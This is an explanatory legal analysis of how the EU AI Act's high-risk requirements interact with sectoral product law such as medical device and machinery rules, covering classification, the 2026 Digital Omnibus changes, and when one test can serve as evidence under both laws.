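# AI Rules and Sectoral Product Law: Reusing Test Evidence and Finding What Neither Covers

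## What manufacturers must prove under product law and the AI Act

Companies that sell regulated products in the European Union have long had to produce evidence that those products are safe. Since 2024 the EU has also had a law specifically on artificial intelligence, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act. A company whose product contains an AI system may therefore have to produce evidence under both the AI Act and the older law of its sector, such as the law on medical devices, machinery, vehicles or banking.

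EU law treats software that reads chest scans and marks possible tumours for a radiologist as a medical device, so the manufacturer must show that it performs as promised and does not put patients at undue risk. The AI Act adds requirements on the scans used for training, the radiologist's ability to overrule the software, and the software's resistance to tampering. Suppose the manufacturer runs the software on several thousand scans from six hospitals and counts the tumours it misses. The study is expensive, and the manufacturer would like to use it under both laws, which raises the question of when one test may count for both. A second question, easier to overlook, is which tests neither law requires. A study on ordinary scans gives no information about scans altered on purpose to hide a tumour, and manufacturers may never test for this if no rule requires it.

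The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, changed several of the clauses that link the AI Act to sectoral law. Accounts written before that date can be wrong about what manufacturers must prove.

### From essential requirements to the CE mark

Legislators once wrote detailed technical specifications into product laws and had to amend the laws whenever technology changed. The "New Approach" of the mid-1980s ended this, according to *FAQs Support document for the NLF*, a guide from Orgalim, the association of Europe's technology industries. From then on, the law contained only essential requirements, which are broad statements of the result a product must achieve, for example that a device must not endanger the patient when staff use it as intended. Engineers decide how to achieve that result.

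Standards supply the missing detail. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has requested from the European standards organisations and whose reference it has published in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities take the product to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The presumption covers only those requirements, so a standard on electrical safety creates no presumption about tumour detection. Following a standard is voluntary, as the European Parliament (2025) noted in a resolution on the system, but a manufacturer that takes another route has to argue for itself that its method satisfies the law.

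The manufacturer must then show, through a procedure called conformity assessment, that the product meets the requirements. For many products the manufacturer does this alone, but for riskier ones the law requires a notified body. This is an independent organisation, often a commercial company, that a member state has designated. It examines the design, the test results or the manufacturer's quality system, depending on the procedure, and issues a certificate if it is satisfied. The scan reader would normally need a notified body.

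The manufacturer compiles a technical file containing the design, the risk analysis, the test reports and the list of standards it applied. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for the product, and puts the CE mark on it. The mark is the manufacturer's own declaration, even where a notified body has issued a certificate. Under the AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the mark on an AI system indicates conformity with the Act's high-risk requirements and with any other EU product law that provides for the mark. One mark on the scan reader will therefore indicate conformity with two laws, and a hospital cannot tell from it which tests the manufacturer ran.

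These laws share a vocabulary because legislators carry the same model provisions into each sectoral act. The EU adopted these provisions, called the New Legislative Framework, in 2008. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes the framework and one of its weaknesses, its focus on the moment when a product first goes on the market. That focus suits a kettle, which stays the same after sale, better than software that its maker may retrain every few months. The Commission's official manual for the whole system is *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (European Commission, 2022).

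Once a product is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand the technical file and order the product withdrawn, but they check only a small share of what is sold. In 2024 they checked 102 products per million inhabitants, up from 82 the year before, according to figures that Ashton cites, and the Commission judged market surveillance insufficient. Protection therefore depends mostly on the evidence the manufacturer gathered before the first sale, and on whether that evidence tests the right thing.

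### Vehicles and banks work differently

A car needs type approval from a national authority before it can be sold. The manufacturer submits a vehicle type, meaning the common design of a model, and a technical service tests representative vehicles against detailed regulations. If the authority approves the type, the manufacturer may sell cars of that type but must attest that each one matches the approved design, and the authority checks that production still matches it. Under the CE system, the manufacturer decides whether a product can go on sale, with or without a notified body's certificate, then issues a declaration and applies the CE mark.

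Finance has no equivalent of the product test. Supervisors authorise the bank or insurer as a firm, then regularly review its capital, governance and risk management for as long as it operates. They can demand changes at any time. A bank needs permission before it can use its own statistical models to calculate its capital needs, and the supervisor reviews those models again later. The evidence is a continuing record of how the firm controls its models, rather than a single file completed by the day of sale.

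The AI Act follows the first pattern. It uses the New Legislative Framework's structure of essential requirements, standards, conformity assessment and CE mark. Evidence from a medical device file therefore fits into it fairly easily, at least in form. A type-approval report or a supervisor's review of a credit model is structured differently, and connecting type approval and financial supervision to the Act required special clauses.

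### What the AI Act requires of a high-risk system

The Act's heavy duties apply to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment and the credit scoring of individuals, or because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the sectoral laws in Annex I. The requirements apply directly only to products in Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices. The duties below fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. For the scan reader, the provider is the manufacturer and the hospital is the deployer.

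| Article of the AI Act | What the provider must do | What this could mean for the scan reader |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find, reduce and keep reviewing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights over the system's whole life | Estimate how often it misses a tumour and what happens to the patient then |
| 10, data | Use suitable data for training and testing, and examine the data for bias | Check that the scans cover the patients and scanner models of the hospitals that will use it |
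| 11, technical documentation | Write, before sale, a file from which an authority can judge compliance | Describe the model, its training and its test results |
| 12, record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Record which software version produced which result |
| 13, information for deployers | Explain in the instructions what the system can do and where it fails | Warn that accuracy drops on low-dose scans |
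| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, supervise and overrule it | Let the radiologist reject a mark, and counter the habit of trusting every mark |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach a suitable level of all three and keep it | Measure missed tumours, try poor images, protect the model against tampering |
| 17, quality management | Run documented procedures for design, testing, data and monitoring after sale | Fix who must approve a retrained model before release |

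None of these articles sets a required level of accuracy. Article 8, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, ties compliance to the system's intended purpose and to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The same miss rate could therefore be tolerable in software that sorts scans for a second look but unacceptable in software that clears patients to go home.

Article 9 does require providers to choose the number before testing. They must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to the copy of the article published by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy. The Digital Omnibus left this wording unchanged. The manufacturer of the scan reader must decide in advance that, say, missing more than one tumour in fifty counts as failure, and may not choose a threshold after seeing the results. A clinical study with no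 threshold set beforehand may be good medical science and still fall short if reused as evidence under Article 9.

### What is new beside classic safety law

Much of the table would be familiar to an engineer who has never worked with AI, because risk analysis, documentation, instructions and quality systems are routine in product safety. Medical device law had also started to focus more on software before the AI Act existed. *Updated guidance on implementation of EU product rules*, from the British standards body BSI, lists an emphasis on software and on the whole product life cycle among the changes in the current device regulations.

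The AI Act's high-risk requirements address other risks. A recital of the Digital Omnibus, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, lists them as bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties, and a lack of transparency. The same recital goes too far in describing the Act as complementing product law "without duplicating" it. Elsewhere in the preamble, legislators accept that the AI Act and the machinery regulation might overlap, and that some sectoral laws may already protect people as well as the Act does or better. They therefore empowered the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties in such cases, with a deadline of 2 August 2027.

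The clearest new requirement concerns training data. A classic safety test examines the finished product, but under Article 10 the provider must also account for the data used to build it. The Act distinguishes training data, from which the model learns its parameters; validation data, which developers use to tune it; and testing data, which they hold back for an independent check before sale. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page calls for all three to be relevant, representative and free of errors, but the article itself requires freedom from errors only to the best extent possible. The difference matters for medical scans, because experienced radiologists disagree about what some images show and no perfectly labelled set exists.

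The scan reader might be biased against patients who were rare in its training scans, finding 95 per cent of tumours overall but only 80 per cent in that group. An average over all patients would hide the gap. The AI Act requires the provider to check the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

Older safety measures, such as the emergency stop on a machine, also let a person intervene. But an emergency stop only helps if the operator can see that something is going wrong. A radiologist looking at a scan the software has left unmarked sees no sign of an error, and after a thousand correct results may stop looking closely. Article 14 of the AI Act covers this tendency to over-rely on the system's output, so a button that overrides the software is not enough on its own.

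Deliberate attack also differs from the wear, faults and careless use that engineers designed most safety testing to address. Engineers can estimate component failure rates from past experience, but an attacker searches for the one input that makes the model fail, so a low average error rate is poor protection.

Product safety law protects health and safety, and often property. Article 1 of the AI Act adds the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter. The Act's definition of a "serious incident", in the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, includes a breach of duties under EU law meant to protect fundamental rights, alongside death, serious harm to health, and damage to infrastructure, property or the environment. A recruitment system that rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin can therefore cause a serious incident even if nobody is physically hurt. Manufacturers of medical devices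 have measured injury for decades, but there is far less agreement about what a test should measure when the harm is to rights, and I expect evidence gathered under sectoral law to help least with such harm.

### When the requirements start to apply

The high-risk requirements are already law, but providers do not yet have to meet them. They apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI systems in regulated products, including the scan reader. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, which postponed them, entered into force six days before the August 2026 deadline.

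The European Union gave two main reasons for the delay. The standards were late, as were the common specifications and guidance that might have replaced them. Many member states were also late in setting up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. Either problem can block a manufacturer that is otherwise ready. Without standards, it has broad phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" and no agreed way to show that it has reached that level. Nobody can designate the notified bodies that are supposed to check compliance until the national authority is working.

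The AI Act's original timetable allowed less time than a European standard takes on average. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports the Commission's figure of six years, which the Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut to four. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the original deadlines fell two and three years later. A standard begun on 1 August 2024 and written at average speed would be ready in August 2030, two years after the last of the new deadlines. The comparison is rough because work on the AI standards started before the Act entered into force.

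If a manufacturer lawfully sells the first unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model after the date without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A scan reader that enters the market in July 2028 could therefore remain on sale for years with only medical device evidence. Systems intended for use by public authorities must meet the requirements by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if their design does not change. This could affect sales to public hospitals if they count as public authorities.

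## When an AI system falls under both laws, one of them or neither

These dates matter only for high-risk systems, and a manufacturer has to work out for itself whether its system is high-risk. Article 6(1) of the AI Act governs AI in regulated products, and Article 6(2) governs the uses listed in Annex III. Depending on the classification, a company may need evidence for the AI Act's high-risk requirements, a sectoral law, both, or neither.

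### Two conditions for AI in products

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), AI in a product is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if it meets two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment for the product, which involves an outside body such as a notified body.

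The scan reader is itself the product, because its manufacturer sells it separately for its own medical purpose, and medical device law regulates it directly. Software that sets the dose in an infusion pump is a component, and the pump is the product. Both examples come from Nils Lölfing, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, as reported in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026). Under the European Commission's draft, AI can be high-risk however it reaches the customer, including as an add-on, a remote service or a software update.

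In July 2026, legislators added exclusions for convenience and optimisation functions. These exclusions apply only to components, so the distinction between product and component now matters more. A company whose software is itself a medical device cannot claim an exclusion by arguing that the software only saves hospitals time.

The condition on third-party assessment is hard to apply to some products. EU product law gives manufacturers a set of assessment procedures, called modules A to H. Under module A the manufacturer checks the product alone, while nearly all the others involve a notified body at some stage. The laws on toys, machinery and radio equipment allow module A for certain products only if the manufacturer has followed harmonised standards covering all the relevant safety requirements. Because manufacturers who follow those standards can avoid the notified body, it is debatable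 whether the law "requires" an outside assessment for these products.

The European Commission says in its draft guidelines that the manufacturer's choice of conformity assessment procedure has no effect on whether the AI is high-risk. It points to the toy safety regulation of November 2025, whose preamble contains the same rule for toys. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warned that this broad reading captures more systems than businesses may have assumed. It is still more sensible than the alternative, which would let a manufacturer choose its own risk class by choosing a procedure.

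Under the Digital Omnibus, these manufacturers can still use module A when their system is high-risk, but only if they also follow harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They cannot yet do so. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still in development.

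Legislators narrowed the third-party condition in one respect. Under the new Article 6(1c), a product does not meet the condition if the sectoral law requires an outside assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety. The main example is radio interference. A smart thermostat falls under radio equipment law, and its manufacturer may be able to assess its electrical safety without a notified body. If a notified body has to check only how the thermostat uses the radio spectrum, that check no longer counts toward classifying the AI inside it as high-risk.

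### Convenience functions and dangerous failures

A component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, as with a camera system that stops a robot when a worker steps into its cell. It is also a safety component if its failure would put people or property in danger, even if its purpose has nothing to do with safety. The definition in Article 3(14) already contained both alternatives, and the Digital Omnibus added the explanation that a safety function depends on intended purpose.

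Some sectoral laws also define "safety component". The European Commission treats those definitions as irrelevant to classification under the AI Act, so a machine builder who checks only the machinery regulation may misclassify a system.

Legislators then added two paragraphs to Article 6. Under paragraph 1a, systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of things like user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience or quality control are not safety components. Under paragraph 1b, systems whose failure would endanger health and safety are safety components even if they meet the description in paragraph 1a.

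Paragraph 1a can exclude software that paragraph 1b includes, in which case paragraph 1b prevails. The European Commission uses the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Efficiency is an optimisation function, which suggests that paragraph 1a excludes the software. But if a fault could produce carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion, paragraph 1b includes it. AI that only learns when the household wants heating remains excluded, since the worst result of a fault is a cold room or a higher bill.

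Paragraph 1a therefore excludes very little. A component that has no safety purpose and whose failure endangers neither people nor property is already outside the definition of a safety component in Article 3(14). The exclusion seems to change the result only where a failure would damage property without endangering people, because the definition mentions property and paragraph 1b does not. An optimiser that could wreck an unmanned production line might therefore be excluded. But the preamble to the Digital Omnibus still describes safety components as systems that could harm "persons or property", so legislators may not have intended this, and a court may have to settle the question.

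Under the European Commission's draft, failures include wrong outputs, loss of function, performance that drifts over time, and late responses. The cause may be inside the product, such as a programming error, or outside it, such as input in an unforeseen format. A failure endangers people if, for example, it puts the product into an unsafe state or blocks a protective response. The danger must be more than a theoretical possibility. Harm to mental health counts, but purely financial loss, damage to reputation and inconvenience do not.

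Several of the draft's examples concern products whose makers might not think of their AI as safety equipment:

- Software that times the closing of lift doors may be there to keep the lift running efficiently, but a malfunction could injure a passenger.
- A carmaker may offer lane assistance as a comfort feature, but the system could steer into another car.
- An agricultural system that decides where to spray may be there to save chemicals, but it could spray people nearby.

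The law firm Paul, Weiss concludes that calling a system a "performance optimiser" will not keep it out of the high-risk class if a realistic failure creates a physical hazard.

The main evidence for the purpose test is the provider's own documents, such as instructions and sales material. For the failure test, the European Commission looks to the system's architecture and an analysis of its failure modes and their effects. Product manufacturers often have such an analysis already, because sectoral law requires them to assess risks, so the first document they reuse may determine whether the AI Act's requirements apply. This gives manufacturers an incentive to look less hard for dangerous failures, because if they find fewer, they may conclude that they have fewer duties.

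Classification also depends on the design of the whole product. In the gas example, the software is a safety component only if the appliance is built so that a software fault could cause the hazard. An independent cut-off that shuts the burner down whatever the software does could therefore, it seems, take the same software out of the high-risk class. That would be good for safety, provided that someone tests the cut-off with the software's worst possible commands.

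The guidelines are not final. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, two months before the Digital Omnibus entered into force, and the draft quotes the old definition. The Commission will probably keep the draft's account of failures, because legislators kept the failure test and repeated it in paragraph 1b. However, the draft refers to failures that "could" endanger people and paragraph 1b to failures that "would", and this difference could still cause arguments.

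Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post from a compliance vendor, reports that the European Commission extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. It appears not to have adopted them by early December. The Commission notes that the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

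### What high-risk status leads to

Duties can differ greatly between systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). For a product in Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device, toy or lift, the manufacturer must use the sectoral conformity assessment to show that the product meets the AI Act's requirements.

Under Article 2(2), almost none of the AI Act applies to products in Section B, which includes cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery. The exceptions are mainly the classification rule itself, a provision on real-world testing, and a block of final articles, most of which amend the sectoral laws. The requirements for high-risk systems apply to these products only when legislators or the Commission write them into sectoral law. According to the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, this will happen "in due course". Until then, lane assistance can be a high-risk AI system without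 its manufacturer having to meet any of the AI Act's requirements on data, oversight or robustness.

An AI system with a use listed in Annex III can be high-risk even if no product law covers it and no outside assessment is required. Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk and do something limited, such as a narrow procedural task. Paul, Weiss notes that the exception does not apply to systems that profile people, and that a provider relying on it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

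Some systems qualify by both routes. Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency falls under Annex III and may also be a medical device that needs a notified body. If it is, the provider follows the conformity assessment in medical device law. The guidelines Eglovitch quotes would classify such software under Article 6(1), which suggests that the later start date of August 2028 applies.

### Four cases

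The table applies these rules to four systems. The app, the packing robot and their details are invented.

| System | Safety component, or itself the product? | Outside assessment required? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that marks possible tumours on scans | Itself the product | Yes | High-risk under Section A; AI Act requirements apply directly from 2 August 2028 |
| App that logs a patient's exercises, a self-certified Class I medical device | Itself the product | No | Not high-risk; medical device law applies without the AI Act's high-risk requirements |
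| AI that adjusts a packing robot's speed to raise output | Safety component if a fault could injure someone | Only for some categories of machine | At most high-risk under Section B; requirements come through machinery law |
| Credit score for a person applying for a loan | Neither, because no product law applies | Not relevant | High-risk under Annex III; AI Act requirements apply from 2 December 2027 |

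EU law classes medical devices by risk, from Class I (lowest) to Class III (highest). Devices in Class IIa and above generally need a notified body, as Lölfing told Eglovitch, and so do most in vitro diagnostic devices, which test samples such as blood. The scan reader needs a notified body but the exercise app does not, so the app's developer has no duty under the AI Act to check the training data for bias or to design for human oversight. The Act's bans on certain practices still apply, as do its transparency rules where relevant.

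The packing robot's software raises output, which is an optimisation function, so paragraph 1a points towards exclusion. But if the software could swing the arm at full speed while a worker is clearing a jam, paragraph 1b makes it a safety component. The manufacturer must then check whether the machinery regulation provides for outside assessment of that category of machine. If it does, the AI is high-risk, but under Section B, so the AI Act's requirements will apply to it through rules that the Commission has to add to the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028. If it doesn't, the software is not high-risk, even with the same dangerous fault.

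Annex III covers AI systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, so a credit-scoring model that rates only companies is outside it, even if the bank built it with the same methods as its model for individuals. The filter in Article 6(3) is unlikely to exempt the model for individuals, because assessing a person's finances to predict repayment normally involves profiling. If it is not exempt, the bank has to combine the AI Act's requirements with financial law, which replaces some of them.

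A system can also fall outside both sets of rules. Suppose a company sells a breathing-exercise app for stress and makes no medical claim, so the app is not a medical device. If no other law in Annex I covers the app and its use is not in Annex III, the company has to produce neither a sectoral technical file nor the AI Act's evidence for high-risk systems. The European Commission says explicitly that Article 6(1) does not extend sectoral law to products that law did not already cover. General consumer safety law still applies, but nobody has to measure whether the app gives worse advice to some users than to others.

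### How a change in product law removes AI duties

The AI Act uses the risk scale in sectoral law for products rather than setting its own, so a change in sectoral law can remove AI duties without any amendment to the AI Act.

Suppose legislators wanted to relieve small medical software companies and moved the scan reader's category from Class IIa to Class I. They would probably debate the cost of notified bodies and the delays they cause. But the scan reader would also cease to be high-risk under Article 6(1), so its manufacturer would no longer have to meet the Act's requirements on training data, logging, oversight and protection against tampering, except where device law also imposed them. None of this would have to be written into the amending law. A manufacturer can cause the same change on a smaller scale by narrowing its product's intended purpose until the device drops a class.

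Borrowing the sectoral scale can leave some AI risks untested, even when a device's class is right about injury. Medical device classes reflect how badly a device might injure a patient, which is a poor guide to whether its training data left out older people or whether an attacker could manipulate it. There are still reasons to borrow the scale. Sectoral regulators know which products injure people, and a Class I device must still be safe under medical device law. The European Commission also says that one aim of Article 6(1) is to avoid unnecessary burdens on low-risk products.

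Conversely, if legislators move a device up a class, its AI may become high-risk even though nobody has examined the AI itself. Legislators who reclassify a product would therefore need to account for the AI duties they are adding or removing, as well as the notified-body fees.

### The dispute over double regulation

The largest attempted change of this kind was made openly, during negotiations over the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position that would have moved every law in Section A to Section B. The high-risk requirements would then no longer have applied directly to medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery.

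The member states' governments, which negotiate with Parliament through the Council, refused. The Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a note of 17 April, records no support among them for "such a radical change in the regulatory architecture". The main objection in the note was that these sectors would be largely exempt from the high-risk rules "in the foreseeable future". Other objections were that supervision would be inconsistent and the law less certain across sectors.

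Instead the Council's presidency offered a package to reduce duplication while keeping Section A:

- a way to limit particular AI Act duties where sectoral law has similar ones
- guidelines on combining the procedures of the two laws
- a narrower definition of "safety component"
- a clarification that risk management need not cover risks the AI does not affect
- a guarantee that manufacturers keep their choice of conformity assessment procedure

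The note listed further concessions in case Parliament wanted more, including new joint standards and the transfer of some laws, with machinery as the example. Negotiators included both in the final deal, reached on the night of 6 May. The amended articles do not include the clarification on risk management. The definition changed, and the Council of the European Union intended this to "clearly reduce" the number of high-risk systems, but it is doubtful that it will, because the failure test remained.

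Machinery was among the most contentious points, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026), the law firm Freshfields' account of the final text. Supporters of moving AI requirements for machinery into sectoral law argued that applying the AI Act on top of existing safety law would duplicate regulation and hinder innovation. The EU already handled AI requirements for cars and aircraft through sectoral law.

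DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a press release of 7 May from a trade association for digital industries, claims that avoiding this duplication by moving machinery saves a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. Its only support is a footnote to a March 2025 study of AI standards by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel. The study was written for the German AI Association, which is also an industry association, and the General Catalyst Institute, the policy institute of a venture capital firm. The release does not show how it derived the figure from the study, and "up to" gives a maximum, which is hard to reconcile with a "typical" company.

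DIGITALEUROPE also has a clear interest. It counts 56,000 businesses as members and led a letter from more than 50 industry associations asking for the transfer. The same release cites a projected fall of nearly 20 per cent in AI investment. That estimate comes from a July 2021 report, when the AI Act was still a proposal, so it cannot reflect the final law.

For products in Section A, the AI Act relies on the sectoral procedure and the Act's requirements form part of that one assessment, so the claim that manufacturers faced "double conformity assessment" is also too strong. A manufacturer could still face duplicate documents, overlapping tests and a notified body with little experience of AI, all of which cost money. But the transfer will not save the full cost of complying with the AI Act. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law, and manufacturers will have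 to pay for evidence on data, oversight and robustness under that law instead. The saving is the difference between the two costs, which nobody can calculate until the Commission has written the new rules.

The Council's fear of a long exemption is well founded for Section B in general, where the requirements arrive "in due course", but less so for machinery, which has a deadline of 2 August 2028, the day the requirements for Section A products start to apply. Factory workers need not lose any protection if the Commission meets that deadline, but if it is late or writes weaker requirements, machines with high-risk AI could go on sale with less evidence than medical devices or toys. Horizontal rules avoid this risk because they protect patients, children and factory workers from the same date, whether or not the Commission finishes a further set of rules in time.

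The dispute continues. DIGITALEUROPE complained that the deal left out medical technology, and a Commission proposal from December 2025 to revise medical device law would make that law the main rulebook for AI in devices. If legislators adopt it, the scan reader, like machinery, would no longer fall directly under the AI Act.

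## How one test can count toward several requirements

Several clauses of the AI Act are meant to keep manufacturers under two laws from having to prove everything twice, as complaints about double regulation suppose they must. The clauses differ in how much checking they leave in place. The mildest allow one file for both laws, but a notified body still examines everything in it. The most far-reaching, which legislators added in July 2026, lets the European Commission limit AI Act duties where sectoral law already protects people equally well.

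These clauses determine what a manufacturer has to submit. Whether a study of hospital scans also shows that the product meets a second requirement depends on what the study measured, in which patients, and against what limit.

### Merging files and procedures

Five provisions of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) combine paperwork and procedures. The Digital Omnibus left them unchanged, so the 2024 wording still applies.

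| Provision | What the manufacturer combines | Choice or duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 8(2) | Testing, reporting and documentation for the AI Act with procedures that sectoral law already requires | Choice |
| Article 9(10) | Risk management | Choice |
| Article 11(2) | Technical documentation, in a single set | Duty |
| Article 17(3) | Quality management | Choice |
| Article 47(3) | EU declaration of conformity, in a single document | Duty |

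The maker of the scan reader must therefore write a single technical file and sign a single declaration, but may run two risk management processes. Articles 8(2) and 11(2) apply only to products in Section A of Annex I. Articles 9(10) and 17(3) also apply to companies that have such processes under other EU law.

Providers who merge their evidence must still prove that they meet every requirement. The clause in Article 8 makes them responsible for a product that is "fully compliant with all applicable requirements", and it allows them to integrate their evidence only "as appropriate". In a summary on its *Article 8* page, the European Commission presents the clause as a way for providers to simplify their work and avoid unnecessary duplication.

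The manufacturer's risk analysis under device law will already include the risk of a missed tumour. Article 9 also requires the manufacturer to consider fundamental rights, so it might add an entry on patients who were rare in the training scans. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus describes three of the merging clauses as a way to fit "an assessment of AI-specific risks" into existing systems, and a company that only relabels its device documents leaves that assessment out.

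Outside checks also continue, because the AI Act's requirements are part of the sectoral assessment. Since July 2026, Article 43(3) has expressly included the quality management system in that assessment.

Legislators applied the same idea to some organisations that use AI. Before a bank uses a credit-scoring system on individuals, it has to assess the effects on their fundamental rights. It will often have written a data protection impact assessment for the same system. Under the new Article 27(4), the bank may refer to the relevant parts of that document or copy them, but only for obligations that the earlier assessment already meets. For example, the bank could reuse an analysis of who can see applicants' data, but that analysis would not help it assess which applicants the model is likely to reject wrongly.

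Companies do not yet know how far they may merge their procedures. The Commission must publish guidelines on Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) by 1 August 2027, one year before the requirements start to apply to products.

### Presumed and deemed compliance

Harmonised standards can save more work than a merged file. Under Article 40(1) of the AI Act, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that" the standard covers them. If one standard set out how to measure missed tumours, and the Commission had published its reference under both medical device law and the AI Act, a single test by that method would create a presumption of conformity under both laws.

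A presumption of conformity shifts the burden of argument to the authority. The authority can still conclude that the product breaks the law if it finds that the scan reader misses far more tumours than the manufacturer reported. This is mostly theoretical for now, because the only published AI Act standard covers quality management and contains no method for testing accuracy.

Under deemed compliance, the law treats a company as having met one duty if it has met another. Legislators chose this approach for certain cybersecurity requirements and for some duties of banks and insurers. An authority then checks only whether the company met the second duty. This works well when the two duties require much the same evidence, but otherwise a company can comply fully without ever running the test that the first duty would have required.

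### The power to limit AI Act duties

Article 2(13) goes further still, because it can remove part of a duty for a whole group of products. It came out of the 2026 compromise over double regulation. The European Union attached two conditions:

- Section A law must contain requirements or obligations that give "an equivalent or higher level of protection" of health, safety or fundamental rights than the AI Act duty in question.
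- The limitation must not reduce "the overall level of protection" that the AI Act provides.

The power covers Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the system itself, and Articles 17 to 25, which contain most duties of providers, importers and distributors. It does not cover monitoring after sale, reporting serious incidents or the duties of deployers. It also does not apply to machinery, which is now in Section B.

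A manufacturer cannot decide that complying with its sectoral law is enough. The Commission has to adopt delegated acts that specify which AI systems and duties are affected, under what conditions, and how far each duty is limited. For example, it could exempt certain medical devices from part of Article 11 on technical documentation if the device file contains specified information about the model.

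Duties "may be limited" if the conditions hold, but the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts by 2 August 2027. If it examined every Section A law and found no equivalent protection, it would apparently still have to adopt something. In the preamble, legislators wrote only that the Commission "should be empowered" to act. The article's firmer wording puts pressure on the Commission to find at least one case of equivalence.

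After an act is adopted, the European Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. An act adopted on the last permitted day might therefore enter into force only in February 2028, six months before the AI Act's requirements apply to products. A manufacturer with a two-year development cycle will have produced most of its evidence by then.

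As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have published a draft under Article 2(13) or opened a consultation on one. The consultation that Osborne Clarke described, which ran until 23 July, was about the guidelines on high-risk classification. Under the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the Commission should consult, including with experts, during its preparatory work, so a draft should come before the final act. Until then, a manufacturer has to plan as if every duty will apply in full.

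The pending revision of medical device law would leave the AI Act only a limited role for these devices, according to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing. A delegated act to limit the AI Act's duties could then be largely pointless, because few of those duties would still apply.

### Why equivalence is hard to prove

The AI Act sets no required level of accuracy, and device law's requirements are also broad, so the Commission has to compare two generally worded requirements and decide whether they protect patients equally well.

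In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, MedTech Europe, which represents makers of medical technology, argues for equivalence on the grounds that device law already requires manufacturers to address risks specific to their technology, including software and algorithms. Bias that causes missed tumours is such a risk, so on this view a competent notified body applying device law should already ask about it.

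The non-profit Health Action International takes the opposite view in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), arguing that device law does not fully address biased training data, a lack of transparency or unequal outcomes across patient groups. It was objecting to the broader plan to remove medical devices from the AI Act's direct requirements, but its argument applies equally to Article 2(13).

The disagreement is about whether a general duty protects people as well as a specific one. A manufacturer that must "address risks" can check that its average performance is good and stop there. If it must examine its training data for bias, it has to produce a document on that subject, and a reviewer can see if the document is missing. Both laws forbid the same dangerous product, but the specific duty makes the danger more likely to be found before sale.

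MedTech Europe's own proposal also weakens the claim that existing device law is enough. The association wants Annex I of the device regulations to include specific AI requirements that explicitly reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. It may want them mainly for clarity, but there would be little to add if device law already gave equal protection.

The medical device regulation and the AI Act can both apply in full if they cover different risks. RAPS's *Navigating convergence and divergence*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes them as designed to work together without conflict, with device law concentrating on clinical safety and performance and the AI Act on bias, transparency and explainability. The article also calls the device regulation the more specific law and the AI Act the more general one. Lawyers use this distinction to decide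 which of two conflicting rules applies, so it is not a reason for the more specific law to prevail if the two don't conflict.

The conditions in Article 2(13) leave two further questions of interpretation. The first condition refers to "health, safety or fundamental rights". Checking training data for bias protects patients' health and their right to equal treatment, but device law might match the AI Act only on health. The phrase "where and to the extent that" suggests limiting the duty only as far as it concerns health. That would fit the text but save the manufacturer little work, because it would still have to examine the same data for discrimination.

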